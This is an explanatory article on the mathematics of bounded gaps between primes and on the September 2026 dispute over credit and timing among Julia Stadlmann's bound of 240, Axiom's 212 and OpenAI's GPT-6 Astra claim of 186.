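# The dispute over OpenAI's prime gap announcement of September 2026

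## Prime gaps and the record of 246 that stood from 2014

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model had proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 186. The record had stood at 246 from 2014 until three days before the announcement, when the mathematician Julia Stadlmann posted a proof of 240. Mathematicians then argued about who deserved credit, OpenAI's timing and how the company framed its result. An earlier race to lower the number, in 2013, had ended very differently.

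### What a bound on prime gaps means

A prime gap is the difference between one prime number and the next. The primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 have the gaps 1, 2, 2, 4, 2. Every gap after the first is even, because every prime after 2 is odd. The average gap near a large number x is about the natural logarithm of x, so gaps grow on average, and primes with a thousand digits are roughly 2,300 apart. Yet pairs that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 59 and 61, still appear as far as anyone has looked. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many of them. Granville (2014), in *Primes in intervals of bounded length*, traces the first clear mention of such pairs to Alphonse de Polignac, a student in Paris, in 1849.

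Number theorists write H1 for the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often. If p_n is the nth prime, then H1 = lim inf (p_{n+1} − p_n). The twin prime conjecture is that H1 = 2. A bound is a proved upper limit on H1, so a smaller bound is a stronger result.

Gaps between consecutive primes can be arbitrarily large. If N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N, then N! + 2 is divisible by 2, N! + 3 by 3, and so on up to N! + N. This gives N − 1 composite numbers in a row, for N as large as you like. The bound H1 ≤ 246 is compatible with such gaps because it means only that, however far along the number line you go, two consecutive primes at most 246 apart still lie ahead. Since there are 123 positive even numbers up to 246, at least one of them must occur as a gap infinitely often, but the proof doesn't identify which.

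### Admissible tuples

Mathematicians look for close pairs of primes indirectly, because nobody knows a direct method. They fix a set of shifts, add each one to a number n, and ask how many of the results are prime as n varies.

Some patterns can produce all primes only finitely many times. For example, the pattern (0, 2, 4) represents the numbers n, n+2 and n+4. Its shifts leave remainders of 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3. These are all the possible remainders, so one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. The three numbers are therefore all prime only when they are 3, 5 and 7.

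The pattern (0, 2, 6) avoids this problem. Its shifts leave remainders 0, 2 and 0 when divided by 3, and all leave 0 when divided by 2, so remainder 1 is missing in both cases. Any larger prime has at least five possible remainders, and three shifts cannot cover them all. Therefore no single prime always divides one of n, n+2 and n+6. All three numbers are prime in 5, 7, 11, then in 11, 13, 17, and again in 17, 19, 23.

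An admissible k-tuple is a list of k whole-number shifts h1 < h2 < … < hk that, for every prime p, leaves out at least one remainder on division by p. Only the primes up to k need checking. The width of the tuple is hk − h1. Leonard Dickson conjectured in 1904 that for every admissible tuple, there are infinitely many whole numbers n for which n + h1, n + h2, …, n + hk are all prime. Nobody has proved this for any tuple of two or more shifts.

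To bound H1, it is enough to show that, for some k, every admissible k-tuple has infinitely many translates containing at least two primes. H1 is then at most the width of the narrowest admissible k-tuple. The problem therefore has two parts, proving this for a small k and finding a narrow admissible tuple of that size. The first k primes larger than k always form an admissible tuple (for k = 3 these are 5, 7 and 11, the pattern (0, 2, 6) again), but computer searches find narrower ones. The narrowest admissible 50-tuple has width 246. Granville prints one that starts 0, 4, 6, 16, 30 and ends 240, 244, 246.

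This method therefore also lowers the record in jumps. The narrowest 49-tuple has width 240, so 240 is the next value below 246 that the method can give. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, calls her result the smallest possible improvement.

### The sieve argument

Mathematicians show that a tuple catches two primes by averaging. For each n between a large number x and 2x, they count the primes among n+h1, …, n+hk. If the average count is above 1, some n has a count of at least 2, because counts are whole numbers. That n gives two primes that differ by at most the width of the tuple. Repeating the argument with larger and larger x gives infinitely many such pairs.

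The plain average is far too small. For 50 shifts near thousand-digit numbers it is about 50 divided by 2,300, or 0.02, and it shrinks as x grows. So one takes a weighted average, giving each n a weight w(n) that is never negative and that is larger where many of the shifted numbers look likely to be prime. The goal becomes

Σ w(n) × (number of primes among n+h1, …, n+hk) > Σ w(n).

If no n gave more than one prime, the left side could not exceed the right. So the inequality forces two primes somewhere.

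The weights must favour values of n for which two of the shifted numbers are prime, but both sums must still be possible to calculate. Weights that selected only those n would be useless, since evaluating them would require already knowing which n give two primes. Sieve weights compromise by depending on the smaller divisors of the shifted numbers, and they are squares, so they are never negative. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım built the version for prime gaps, called the GPY method, in 2005.

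The right-hand sum is fairly routine. For the left-hand sum, you have to count the n for which, for example, n+h1 is prime and n+h2 is divisible by some number d, which amounts to counting primes with a given remainder on division by d. This requires primes to be spread evenly among the possible remainders. On division by 10, for instance, large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. Even distribution was proved in the nineteenth century for any one fixed divisor, but sieve weights involve many divisors at once (the moduli), and these grow with x.

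The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from the 1960s, covers that case. It guarantees that for primes up to x, the total error from assuming equal shares stays small over all moduli up to a little less than the square root of x, or x to the power 1/2. The error can be large for only a few individual moduli. The GPY method just failed to give a finite bound with exponent 1/2 and would have succeeded with any larger exponent. Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which allows any exponent below 1, it gave H1 ≤ 16.

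### From 70,000,000 to 246

In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved estimates for moduli beyond the square root. He used only smooth moduli, those with no large prime factor, because they can be split into two factors of roughly any chosen sizes, which made the estimates possible. His exponent of 1/2 + 1/584 was enough for k = 3,500,000 and hence H1 ≤ 70,000,000, the first finite bound. Zhang wrote that lowering the bound was an open problem he would not discuss.

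Others began lowering Zhang's bound at once. The participants recalled these early improvements in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, published under a collective pseudonym as Polymath (2014). A week after Zhang's preprint, Lewko remarked on a web forum that replacing one crude estimate gave 63,374,611. A week later Trudgian lowered the bound to 59,874,594 in a short preprint, and a few days after that Morrison reached 59,470,640 in a blog post. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, did a quick calculation, posted 58,885,998 and tried to go back to his real work, but he kept returning to the problem. He recalled that ten minutes of effort gave a chance to "claim, however briefly, the 'world record'".

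Tao looked back on those weeks less fondly in 2026, saying that time pressure had pushed authors to cut corners in writing and checking, according to *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026), a Chinese report on his posts. On 4 June 2013 he had proposed turning the contest into a Polymath project, an open online collaboration on a model that Timothy Gowers had devised. The group retroactively adopted Morrison's blog post as the project's first thread.

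Some people objected that such a prominent project would discourage others from working on the subject. The organizers expected a surge of interest with or without the project, and outsiders did keep posting preprints. Small improvements now contributed to a shared record instead of becoming rival ones. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line. Three groups improved the estimates on primes, a fourth used these to get a smaller k, and a fifth used the new k to get a narrower tuple. This happened daily for several weeks. Pintz posted his own improvements, and within a day or two the group had corrected some of the arithmetic and reached a bound of about 280,000. He later contributed a better way of truncating the sieve. Philippe Michel, who with three colleagues contributed a simpler treatment of Zhang's hardest estimates, thought they would never have made such a technical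 improvement public without the project. The bound settled at 4,680, with k = 632.

Then James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate at Oxford, found a better route. He had stayed away from the project's territory to avoid competing with it, but went back to an old idea about the weights. In the GPY method, the weight depends on divisors of the product of all the shifted numbers. In *Small gaps between primes* (2013), Maynard let it depend on the divisors of each shifted number separately. This requires choosing a function F(t1, …, tk), where each t measures, on a logarithmic scale, the size of a divisor of one shifted number, and t1 + … + tk ≤ 1. Let I be the integral of F², which corresponds to the total weight. Let J_i be the result of integrating F over t_i, squaring, and integrating over the remaining variables, which corresponds to the weight falling on primes at the ith shift.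 Let M_k be the largest achievable value of (J_1 + … + J_k)/I. With the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, the weighted average number of primes can be made as close as one likes to M_k/4, so it is enough to find a k with M_k > 4. Maynard showed, without using any of Zhang's new estimates, that k = 105 works, and the narrowest 105-tuple has width 600.

Maynard joined the second phase of the project, Polymath8b. Larger computations brought k down to 54, for a bound of 270. But *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (Polymath, 2014) also proved that M_50 is below 4, so more computation could not bring k down to 50 in Maynard's original setup. The project reached 50 with the "epsilon trick", which enlarges the region where F may be nonzero but counts less of the weight on primes. Green's lecture notes from early 2014, *Bounded gaps between primes*, give 252 as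 the current bound. By April the bound was 246, and lowering it further seemed to require enormous amounts of computation.

| Result | Size of tuple, k | Bound on H1 | Evenness of primes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Beyond the square root, smooth moduli only |
| Polymath8a, 2013 | 632 | 4,680 | The same, with a larger exponent |
| Maynard, 2013 | 105 | 600 | Bombieri–Vinogradov |
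| Polymath8b, 2014 | 50 | 246 | Bombieri–Vinogradov |

The last two rows do not use the estimates behind the breakthrough, even though the first phase had strengthened them. *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* (Polymath, 2014) raised the exponent to 1/2 + 7/300. Stadlmann explains most clearly why the estimates drop out. A larger exponent allows a slightly higher total t1 + … + tk, but the estimates apply only to smooth moduli, which limits each individual t to a low maximum. The total rises by less than five per cent, which is enough to outweigh this restriction for intervals containing three or more primes, but not for H1. Polymath tried other ways of combining the ingredients and found that they either gave no better numbers or required too much computation. Stadlmann obtained 240 by finding a way to use both kinds of estimate together.

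Assuming a generalized form of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, Polymath lowered the bound to 6. It also showed that purely sieve-theoretic methods cannot lower it further, so they cannot prove the twin prime conjecture, which requires a bound of 2.

### Priority and Lean

By custom, mathematicians give priority, the recognition for having obtained a result first, to whoever first makes a full proof public. This is usually done by posting a preprint on arXiv, a server that dates each submission. Journal review comes later and can take years, though Zhang was an exception, since the *Annals of Mathematics* had accepted his paper before most specialists had heard of it. Dates can matter a good deal. Pintz (2014) pointed out in *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* that the smoothed sieve crucial to Zhang's solution had been on arXiv since 27 February 2006, before it came to Zhang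 on 3 July 2012.

Mathematicians are expected to cite the work they built on and anyone who proved the same result independently, published or not. Maynard's paper, citing a private communication, acknowledges that Tao had independently proved its main theorem with a slightly weaker bound, and mathematicians now speak of the Maynard–Tao method. When two proofs appear almost together, both normally get credit, as happened in 2014 when Maynard and a group of four posted independent solutions to a question of Paul Erdős about unusually large prime gaps within a day of each other. The custom works less well for collaborations that publish under a pseudonym, such as Polymath. Maynard and Pace Nielsen, both early in their careers, wrote that they had joined Polymath knowing that a hiring or tenure committee might give them little credit for it.

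The date of a proof matters only if the proof is correct, and long proofs are hard to get right. The first Polymath paper was originally 163 pages long. Emmanuel Kowalski checked it line by line and found one minor mistake, and the referees then found a few more.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that automates this part of the work. An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, producing a formalization, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows logically from the definitions and from results already in place. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and check what the formalization assumes. If it takes the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem as given, for example, Lean has checked only the steps that come after that theorem.

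In July 2026, Lean's *Bounded gaps between primes*, a page that poses a formal proof of the 246 bound as a challenge, still listed it as unsolved. The formal statement is short: for every n there are primes p < q with n ≤ p and q − p ≤ 246. Proving it in Lean was hard because its main mathematical library defined primes and included some estimates for counting them, but lacked the kind of sieve the argument needs.

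## Stadlmann's proof of 240 and her decision to publish it

Julia Stadlmann's proof of 240 is a conventional single-author paper of 34 pages that includes a computation she programmed herself. An article in the Polish technology press, *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (Kowal, 2026), says she works at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Before that she was a doctoral student at the University of Oxford under James Maynard. Her Oxford profile page from those years, *Julia Stadlmann*, lists sieve theory and the gaps between primes among her interests.

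### Her earlier work on runs of primes

In her 2025 paper in *Advances in Mathematics*, *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes*, Stadlmann bounded H_m, the smallest distance from first to last that occurs infinitely often among runs of m + 1 consecutive primes. H_1 is the case of two primes. Maynard had shown that H_m is at most a constant times m³e^(4m). Polymath lowered the 4 in the exponent to about 3.822, R. C. Baker and A. J. Irving lowered it to 3.815, and Stadlmann's paper lowered it to 3.8075.

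All three improvements relied on estimates of Zhang's type, and Stadlmann's paper added a new one for smooth moduli. None of this helped with H1, because restricting the argument to smooth moduli still lost too much. Her 2026 paper is about using the longer reach of these estimates while losing less from that restriction.

### Enlarging the region

Stadlmann uses Maynard's sieve weights. She writes the divisor of the ith shifted number as x^(ti), and a function F(t1, …, tk) sets how much each combination of divisors counts. The more combinations F may use, the better the chance that some F puts enough weight on primes. So she first needs a large region of points (t1, …, tk) for which the primes are still provably spread evenly.

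Each weight is a square, so two sets of divisors appear in every sum, and the modulus is roughly the product of them all. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli up to a little less than x^(1/2). Sharing this equally between the two sets gives each of them x^(1/4), and the region is

t1 + … + tk ≤ 1/4.

This is Maynard's original region on a different scale (his limit was 1).

Stadlmann adds a second region, in which the sum lies between 1/4 and 1/4 + ω for some small ω. Coordinates above a threshold δ count as large, and in this region the sum of a point's large coordinates must stay under a cap that depends on how many there are. For example, if δ is 0.028 and the cap for a single large coordinate is 0.15, a point with 49 coordinates of 0.0052 each, which sum to about 0.255, is allowed because none is large. A point with the same sum but one coordinate of 0.2 is excluded. The condition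 keeps points whose divisors consist mostly of small primes, the case in which estimates of Zhang's type work.

The difficulty arises when the two sets of divisors come from different regions. If both come from the first region, the modulus is below x^(1/2) and the old theorem is enough. But a point in the first region may put its whole 1/4 into a single coordinate, and that divisor may be a prime of size about x^(1/4). A set from the other region can then make the modulus larger than x^(1/2). Such a modulus is far from smooth. It also fails dense divisibility, the looser condition that Polymath had used in place of smoothness, which requires roughly that a modulus split repeatedly into factors of nearly any chosen sizes. Neither Polymath's estimates nor Stadlmann's own from 2025 applied to it directly.

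These moduli do have a large smooth factor. Terence Tao centred his one-sentence summary of the preprint on this property, writing that Stadlmann "develops an equidistribution theorem for numbers with a large smooth factor". eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* reproduces the summary.

### New estimates from old proofs

To prove that primes are evenly spread over large moduli, number theorists usually break the function that picks out the primes into pieces and prove an estimate for each type of piece. Each piece is a sum over products of two or more factors whose sizes are roughly known. In the proofs Stadlmann needed, the modulus must have a divisor of a suitable size, often close to the size of one of those factors. Smooth moduli have divisors of nearly every size, so earlier authors could assume smoothness, or something close to it, and take whatever divisor they needed.

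Stadlmann reexamined five existing estimates, three by Polymath, one by Baker and Irving, and one of her own, and recorded which divisors each proof actually used. Three of the five require only that the modulus has one divisor r in a particular range. One of the Polymath estimates also requires a divisor u of what remains after dividing the modulus by r. Her own requires r, u and a divisor of r, each in its own range.

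She also replaced one bound on exponential sums (sums of complex numbers on the unit circle, which measure how unevenly a sequence is spread) with a simpler bound that may be weaker but needs no further factor. The original proofs total more than 50 pages. She wrote out only the changes and advised readers to keep the originals open. This is reasonable for specialists, but nobody can check the new estimates from her paper alone.

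The remaining step is to show that the moduli from the enlarged region have the required divisors. The argument for a single divisor is short. For a modulus of size about x^(1/2), the goal is to find a divisor between x^a and x^b, where b − a is at least δ. The prime factors below x^δ are easy to handle. The larger factors are harder to handle and must be split into two groups, with exponents that add up to at most b in the first group and at most 1/2 − a in the second.

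The small primes then go into the first pile one at a time. Once they are all there, the first pile must total at least a, because the whole modulus has exponent about 1/2 and the second pile holds no more than 1/2 − a. Each small prime adds less than δ, and the target range is at least δ wide, so the running total cannot jump over it. When the total is inside the range, the product of the primes in the first pile is the divisor.

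The caps on large coordinates guarantee that such a sorting is always possible. When an estimate needs two or three divisors, the same idea works with three or four piles but requires tighter caps.

### Harman's sieve and the ratio of integrals

These estimates may still not cover some pieces of the prime-counting function, namely certain products of five primes. Harman's sieve avoids the need to estimate them. Stadlmann subtracts these products from the function that equals 1 at primes and 0 elsewhere, which gives a function ρ(n) that is never larger. If the weighted count with ρ is large enough to force two primes, the true count is too. Baker and Irving had introduced the method to this problem.

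There are two costs. The sum of ρ is smaller than the number of primes by some fraction c1, and ρ can be negative, though never below some −c2. Both enter the inequality that the proof must establish:

[k(1 − c1)J − k·c2·K] / I > 1.

Here I and J are the integrals from Maynard's method, where I gives the total weight and J gives the weight on primes at one shift. Because of Polymath's epsilon trick, J omits a thin strip at the outer edge of the region. K is the integral of F² over that strip, where negative values of ρ could cause problems. The factor k appears because F is symmetric in the k shifts. Any F that satisfies the inequality proves the bound for that k.

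### The parameters of the final proof

In the last section of the paper, Stadlmann chooses specific numbers for k = 49, the tuple size that gives 240.

| Parameter | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.253 | Replaces 1/4 as the basic limit on the sum of the coordinates |
| ε | 0.0075 | Size of the epsilon enlargement |
| δ | 0.028 | Threshold above which a coordinate counts as large |
| Cap, one or two large coordinates | 0.15 | Limit on their sum |
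| Cap, three or more | 0.17 | Limit on their sum |

The coordinates of a point can therefore add up to almost A + ε = 0.2605. In the sums over primes, one of the two sets of divisors stays below A − ε = 0.2455, so the largest modulus has exponent 0.506, only 0.006 above the square root's 0.5. Polymath's estimates for smooth moduli had reached about 0.523, so the proof uses a small part of the extra range, but for many more moduli than they covered.

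The final region is also simpler than the union of two regions that Stadlmann uses to introduce the method. The caps apply to every point, including those whose sum is below 1/4, so no coordinate exceeds 0.15 and prime factors near x^(1/4) never arise. The moduli can still have prime factors far above x^0.028, so the relaxed estimates are still needed. Capping the large coordinates everywhere probably makes little difference, because the 49 coordinates add up to about 0.26, which puts their average near 0.005, and most of the region lies well away from the caps.

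With these numbers, a reader can check the sorting into piles by hand. The large coordinates of two points add up to at most 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.34. In every condition but one, the first pile has room for more than 0.34, so they all go there. The exception comes from Stadlmann's 2025 estimate, where the first pile has room for 0.32 and the second for 0.07. If either point has at most two large coordinates, the total is at most 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32, which fits in the first pile. If both points have three or more, the smallest large coordinate at either point is above 0.028 and below 0.057, because each point's large coordinates add up to at most 0.17. Moving one of these smallest coordinates to the second pile leaves less than 0.32 in the first.

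Other conditions are tighter. One requires a quantity, here 0.0285, to be at least δ = 0.028, so these parameters could not change much without changing the others.

With Stadlmann's choice of parameters, Harman's sieve discards nothing, because the products she would have to subtract consist of five primes, each larger than x^(1/5), and there are no such products. So ρ is the indicator function of the primes, c1 and c2 are both zero, and the inequality reduces to 49·J/I > 1.

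Stadlmann reports that she found an F for which the ratio exceeds 1. She does not give the ratio's value or the coefficients of F in the version she posted on 31 August.

### Integrating in 49 variables

Finding F is a linear algebra problem whose inputs take a lot of computation. Stadlmann starts with a list of symmetric polynomials, ones that don't change when you swap variables, and looks for the best combination of them. I and 49·J are quadratic expressions in the coefficients of the combination, defined by two matrices, M1 and M2. An eigenvector of M2·M1⁻¹ for its largest eigenvalue gives a good choice of coefficients. Maynard and Polymath had used the same approach.

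Every entry of the matrices is an integral in 48 or more variables, and it must be computed exactly because small errors quickly produce wrong results. Convenient formulas exist for Maynard's simple region, but they don't work once large coordinates are capped. Stadlmann found that Mathematica, a standard program for symbolic mathematics, could take ten minutes or more on a polynomial in just ten variables, and the time seemed to grow exponentially, which made 49 variables infeasible.

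She solved this by avoiding integration altogether. Any point in the region has some large coordinates and some small ones. Because the polynomials are symmetric, only the number of large ones matters, and with a threshold of 0.028 and a cap of 0.17 there can be at most six. The region therefore breaks into a manageable number of pieces.

The building blocks are two simpler regions, one where all the coordinates are small and one where all are large. On each of them, the integral of a term such as

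t1^a1 … tk^ak (1 − t1 − … − tk)^b

is itself a polynomial in δ, whose coefficients depend only on the whole-number part of 1/δ. Stadlmann found a recursion that gives these coefficients for k variables from those for k − 1. A piece with both large and small coordinates then corresponds to a matrix multiplied on one side by the coefficients for the small coordinates and on the other by those for the large ones. The full calculation is a long series of multiplications of very large matrices.

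Once the matrices are complete, she approximates the eigenvector, rounds its entries to fractions and recalculates the ratio exactly. The rounding does not weaken the proof, because she uses approximate arithmetic only to choose F, and any F with a ratio above 1 will do, even if it is not the best one.

Stadlmann writes that computing the matrix entries could still take days, even after much work on speeding up the code, and that the program used a great deal of memory because she had favoured speed. These limits determined which polynomials she could use. Polymath had reached 246 with polynomials of degree up to 27, in a calculation that, according to 梦晨, took two weeks of computer time. Stadlmann gives her own limit as 21 in the introduction and as 19 in the section on the computation. Either way, she proved a stronger result with a much smaller set of polynomials, which is good evidence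 that the enlarged region helps a lot. 梦晨 reports that Maynard called computational methods one of her strengths and the key to this result.

The computation was also the hardest part for outsiders to check at first. Stadlmann promised to upload the full code once she had added enough comments to make it readable. Until then, a specialist could check the estimates and parameters line by line but would have had to write a new program to confirm the last inequality.

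### A proof of concept

Stadlmann calls 240 a proof of concept and writes that "due to time limitations, this paper only proves the minimal possible improvement." She also cites limited resources, and says she had developed the more general results in order to prove better bounds.

The paper supports this. The final proof doesn't use most of the paper's general machinery. The theory allows a region with several layers, with looser caps where the sum of the coordinates is smaller, but Stadlmann uses only one layer. She describes a computer search that would find nearly optimal caps, but picks round numbers that she can check by hand. Harman's sieve would allow parameters beyond the point where the estimates cover the primes completely, with some loss in c1 and c2. A larger computer could handle polynomials of higher degree.

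Kowal reports that, according to unnamed mathematicians, Stadlmann could have reached a bound close to the 212 that Axiom Math announced three days later if she had had more time and computing power. That seems plausible, since he also says that Axiom's researchers started from her ideas.

### Why she posted on 31 August

A mathematician would normally keep working on an unfinished improvement of this kind, but by late August there was a reason not to. On 22 August, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that an AI company had lowered the bound on prime gaps "significantly". The company was allegedly holding the result back to maximise its marketing effect, perhaps until it released a new model. The account did not name the company, give a number or cite a source.

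theHigherGeometer disliked the idea of timing a result for commercial gain. A delay because of a journal's embargo would be more acceptable, the post added, but mathematicians tend not to publish in journals that have embargoes.

Nine days later Stadlmann posted her preprint. Two news reports link the timing to OpenAI. Kowal writes that she had worked on combining the techniques for about two years, lowered the bound to 240 in the summer of 2026, and published at the end of August partly because she had heard that OpenAI might be working on a similar problem. 梦晨 writes that Stadlmann had a first proof several months earlier and was trying to strengthen it when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish on the same problem. In this account, she then uploaded what she had, saying that she could not compete with a company's computing power.

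Neither report is strong evidence on its own. 梦晨 takes the story of the earlier proof, and the remark about computing power, from Wikipedia. The same article gives Axiom's bound as 220 instead of 212, and credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.1 with a bound of 260, which would have been worse than the 2014 record. The only source Kowal names is OpenAI's paper on its own bound. He also links to it where he describes Stadlmann's reasons, and he doesn't quote her. He may have drawn on Mackenzie (2026) too, since *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* covered the controversy in Science News two days earlier under a very similar headline.

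In the paper, Stadlmann says that time was short but doesn't explain why, and she mentions neither AI nor a competing result. One commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, thought her remarks sounded as if she knew an AI result was coming and had rushed to publish first. On 3 September, theHigherGeometer suggested more cautiously that the improvement was so small because the technique was the real novelty, and "perhaps" because the rumour had made the work urgent.

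The rumour probably hastened the paper. Stadlmann built general machinery for better bounds, then published the smallest possible improvement, with the code still to come, just over a week after the rumour became public. The text also looks hurried in places. Besides the two different figures for the degree of the polynomials, the main theorem has H_m where it should have H1, and the final section opens by promising to conclude the proof of 246. These slips are weak evidence of haste, since first versions of preprints often contain similar ones.

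What she had heard is less certain. Both news reports name OpenAI, but the public rumour did not. She may have learned more in private, or later writers may have added the name after OpenAI's announcement on 3 September.

梦晨 reports that Stadlmann used no AI tools for the mathematics, the code or the writing, and that Tao praised the paper as the work of one mathematician using traditional numerical computation. theHigherGeometer also described her work as free of AI. The paper's method fits these accounts, since it adapts published estimates, including her own, and relies on a program built for one particular family of integrals.

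Posting early made sense because priority customarily goes to the first full proof made public. If Stadlmann had waited to get a better bound and a company had then announced a much lower one, she would have had a new method but no record. Posting on 31 August established the date of her method and made her the first person to lower the bound in twelve years. It also gave the method to everyone else, including companies with far more computing power than she had, while most of the possible gains were still unclaimed.

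## The announcements of 3 September and the objections to their timing and framing

Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI systems to prove theorems, was the first to publicly improve on Stadlmann's bound. On the morning of Thursday 3 September it announced that its system AxiomProver had reached 212. A few hours later OpenAI published a proof of 186, and the same afternoon it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it credited with the proof.

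### Axiom's 212 and the conflicting figures

According to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a Chinese news report from the next day, Axiom presented 212 as building on Stadlmann's work and said that the distance between a human dream and a mathematical proof could shrink from a lifetime to a few hours.

Three days is fast, but Axiom already knew the older argument well. Over the summer, Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues had written out the proof of the 246 bound in Lean as an Axiom project, described in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, is one of the paper's 42 authors. 凤凰网 quotes Ono calling 3 September the craziest day in the history of number theory but doesn't mention that he had worked with Axiom.

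OpenAI then posted a proof of 186 on the code-hosting site GitHub. Tony Feng, a mathematician at Berkeley, told the Axiom team that because of this, their world record announcement might no longer be accurate. Online commenters estimated that the two announcements were one to two hours apart, while 凤凰网 reported "a few hours". Neither source gives the time of Axiom's post.

The rivals' numbers in 梦晨's article, 220 for Axiom and 260 for Anthropic's Claude, are probably mistakes. 凤凰网, Kowal and theHigherGeometer all give 212 for Axiom, and 220 makes little mathematical sense. The narrowest admissible tuples of 45, 46 and 47 shifts have widths of 212, 216 and 226, so a proof that works for 46 shifts gives 216, and there would be no reason to claim 220. The figure of 260 has the same problem, since the nearest widths are 254 and 264.

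Anthropic may still have had a result. Terence Tao mentioned a third company in a post that afternoon, and theHigherGeometer (2026) could not tell which one he meant. Some commenters inferred from activity on the social network X that it was Anthropic. None of these accounts points to a proof or gives a plausible number, so Anthropic's bound, if it had one, is unknown.

### The launch, hour by hour

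The best record of the afternoon comes from a Fortune article on a different subject. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement to see how its benchmark scores had changed. OpenAI had sent journalists an embargoed draft and planned to publish at 2 p.m. Eastern time.

| Eastern time, 3 September | Event |
|---|---|
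| Morning | Axiom announces 212 |
| Within hours | OpenAI's proof of 186 appears on GitHub |
| Shortly after 2:00 p.m. | OpenAI publishes the launch announcement, then withdraws it |
| 2:23 p.m. | The Internet Archive takes its first copy of the announcement |
| 2:53 p.m. | Tao posts his criticism |
| 3:32 p.m. | OpenAI tweets the link, which returns an error |
| 3:50 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posts the link and mentions "a little snag" |
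| About 4:50 p.m. | Fortune can open the page |
| 4:52 p.m. | theHigherGeometer writes that the August rumour has come true |

Tao posted his objection more than half an hour before OpenAI first tweeted the announcement, so he cannot have been reacting to the publicity that followed. The time of his post comes from its ID number, which Mastodon, the software behind the network he used, generates from the time of posting.

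OpenAI first told Fortune that a bug in its publishing system had caused the withdrawal, and then blamed an internet outage. Later it said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmark scores. Forlini's account doesn't connect the withdrawal with prime gaps.

### What OpenAI wrote about the result

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is mostly about computer use, coding, office work and cybersecurity. The prime gap results get one sentence in the main text, under the heading "Advancing scientific discovery": "Today, we're sharing two further results on the gaps between prime numbers." The details are in two footnotes.

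In the footnote on short gaps, OpenAI wrote that 246 had been the best known bound for more than a decade and that Julia Stadlmann, whose name it linked, had "recently improved that bound to 240". It added that "Astra helped establish a stronger bound of 186", but did not mention Axiom's 212. Readers who did not follow the footnote would not have seen Stadlmann's name. Forlini found that OpenAI kept editing the page after publication, but the changes she lists are all to benchmark scores.

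The word "helped" in the announcement doesn't quite match the paper, because it allows for a human contribution. *Improved short gaps between primes* lists OpenAI as its only author, and its abstract credits the model with the whole proof, ending, "The proof is due to GPT 6 Astra." OpenAI named no mathematician who had worked on it.

With the paper, OpenAI released Lean files, a numerical certificate and an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it had written out while working. In the announcement it left out much of what a reader would need to judge the model's ability:

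- who chose the problem, and what instructions the model received;
- how much computing the proof took, and what it cost;
- what OpenAI's staff contributed before, during or after the model's work;
- how many runs on this problem failed, and how many other problems the model tried without success.

The abridged reasoning includes some dead ends. 凤凰网 describes one in which the model tried to make the argument work for 41 shifts but kept getting a ratio of about 0.997, when it needed more than 1. OpenAI showed these failures within a successful attempt, but did not say how many other attempts failed.

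OpenAI did not give a token cost for the 186 result. It had been slightly more forthcoming in August, when it published ten results from the same model, then unreleased. Scientific American reported that OpenAI put the total token cost of those ten at $2,000. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies measure and charge for a model's work.

### The separate paper on long gaps

A bound such as 186 means that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 186 apart. The second result, in OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, concerns how far apart consecutive primes can get. Let G(X) be the largest gap between consecutive primes up to X. Mathematicians prove lower bounds on G(X), so here a larger bound is stronger.

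The question is how much larger the largest gap must be than the average gap, which is about log X. In the table, log₂ X means log log X, log₃ X means log log log X, and so on. Each bound holds for large enough X, up to a constant factor.

| Result | Lower bound on G(X) |
|---|---|
| Erdős | log X · log₂ X / (log₃ X)² |
| Rankin | log X · log₂ X · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² |
| Ford, Green, Konyagin, Maynard and Tao | log X · log₂ X · log₄ X / log₃ X |
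| GPT-5.6 Sol | log X · log₂ X / log₄ X |
| GPT-6 Astra | log X · (log₂ X)² · log₄ X / (log₃ X)² |

Astra's bound is better than Rankin's by a factor of log₂ X. This factor is about 7.7 for primes with a thousand digits and grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

The usual way to find a long gap between primes is to build a long run of composite numbers. For each prime p up to some limit x, you choose a remainder, and every position in the run that leaves that remainder when divided by p becomes a multiple of p. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a starting point for the run that makes all these choices hold at once. Small primes cover most positions easily. The remaining positions are harder, because in Rankin's version each needs its own unused prime.

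Astra's proof covers the leftover positions with primes larger than x. The whole run can be moved along by any multiple of the product of the primes up to x without disturbing the positions already covered. The proof needs one of about eˣ such moves to make every leftover position composite as well. It weights the moves and shows that the average number of uncovered positions is below 1. Since this number is whole for each move, some move must leave none uncovered. The proofs of 240 and 186 use the reverse of this step, where an average above 1 forces two primes.

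The long-gaps paper is eight pages long and comes with a complete Lean proof. The paper on 186 is 39 pages long, and its formalization assumes some results without proof.

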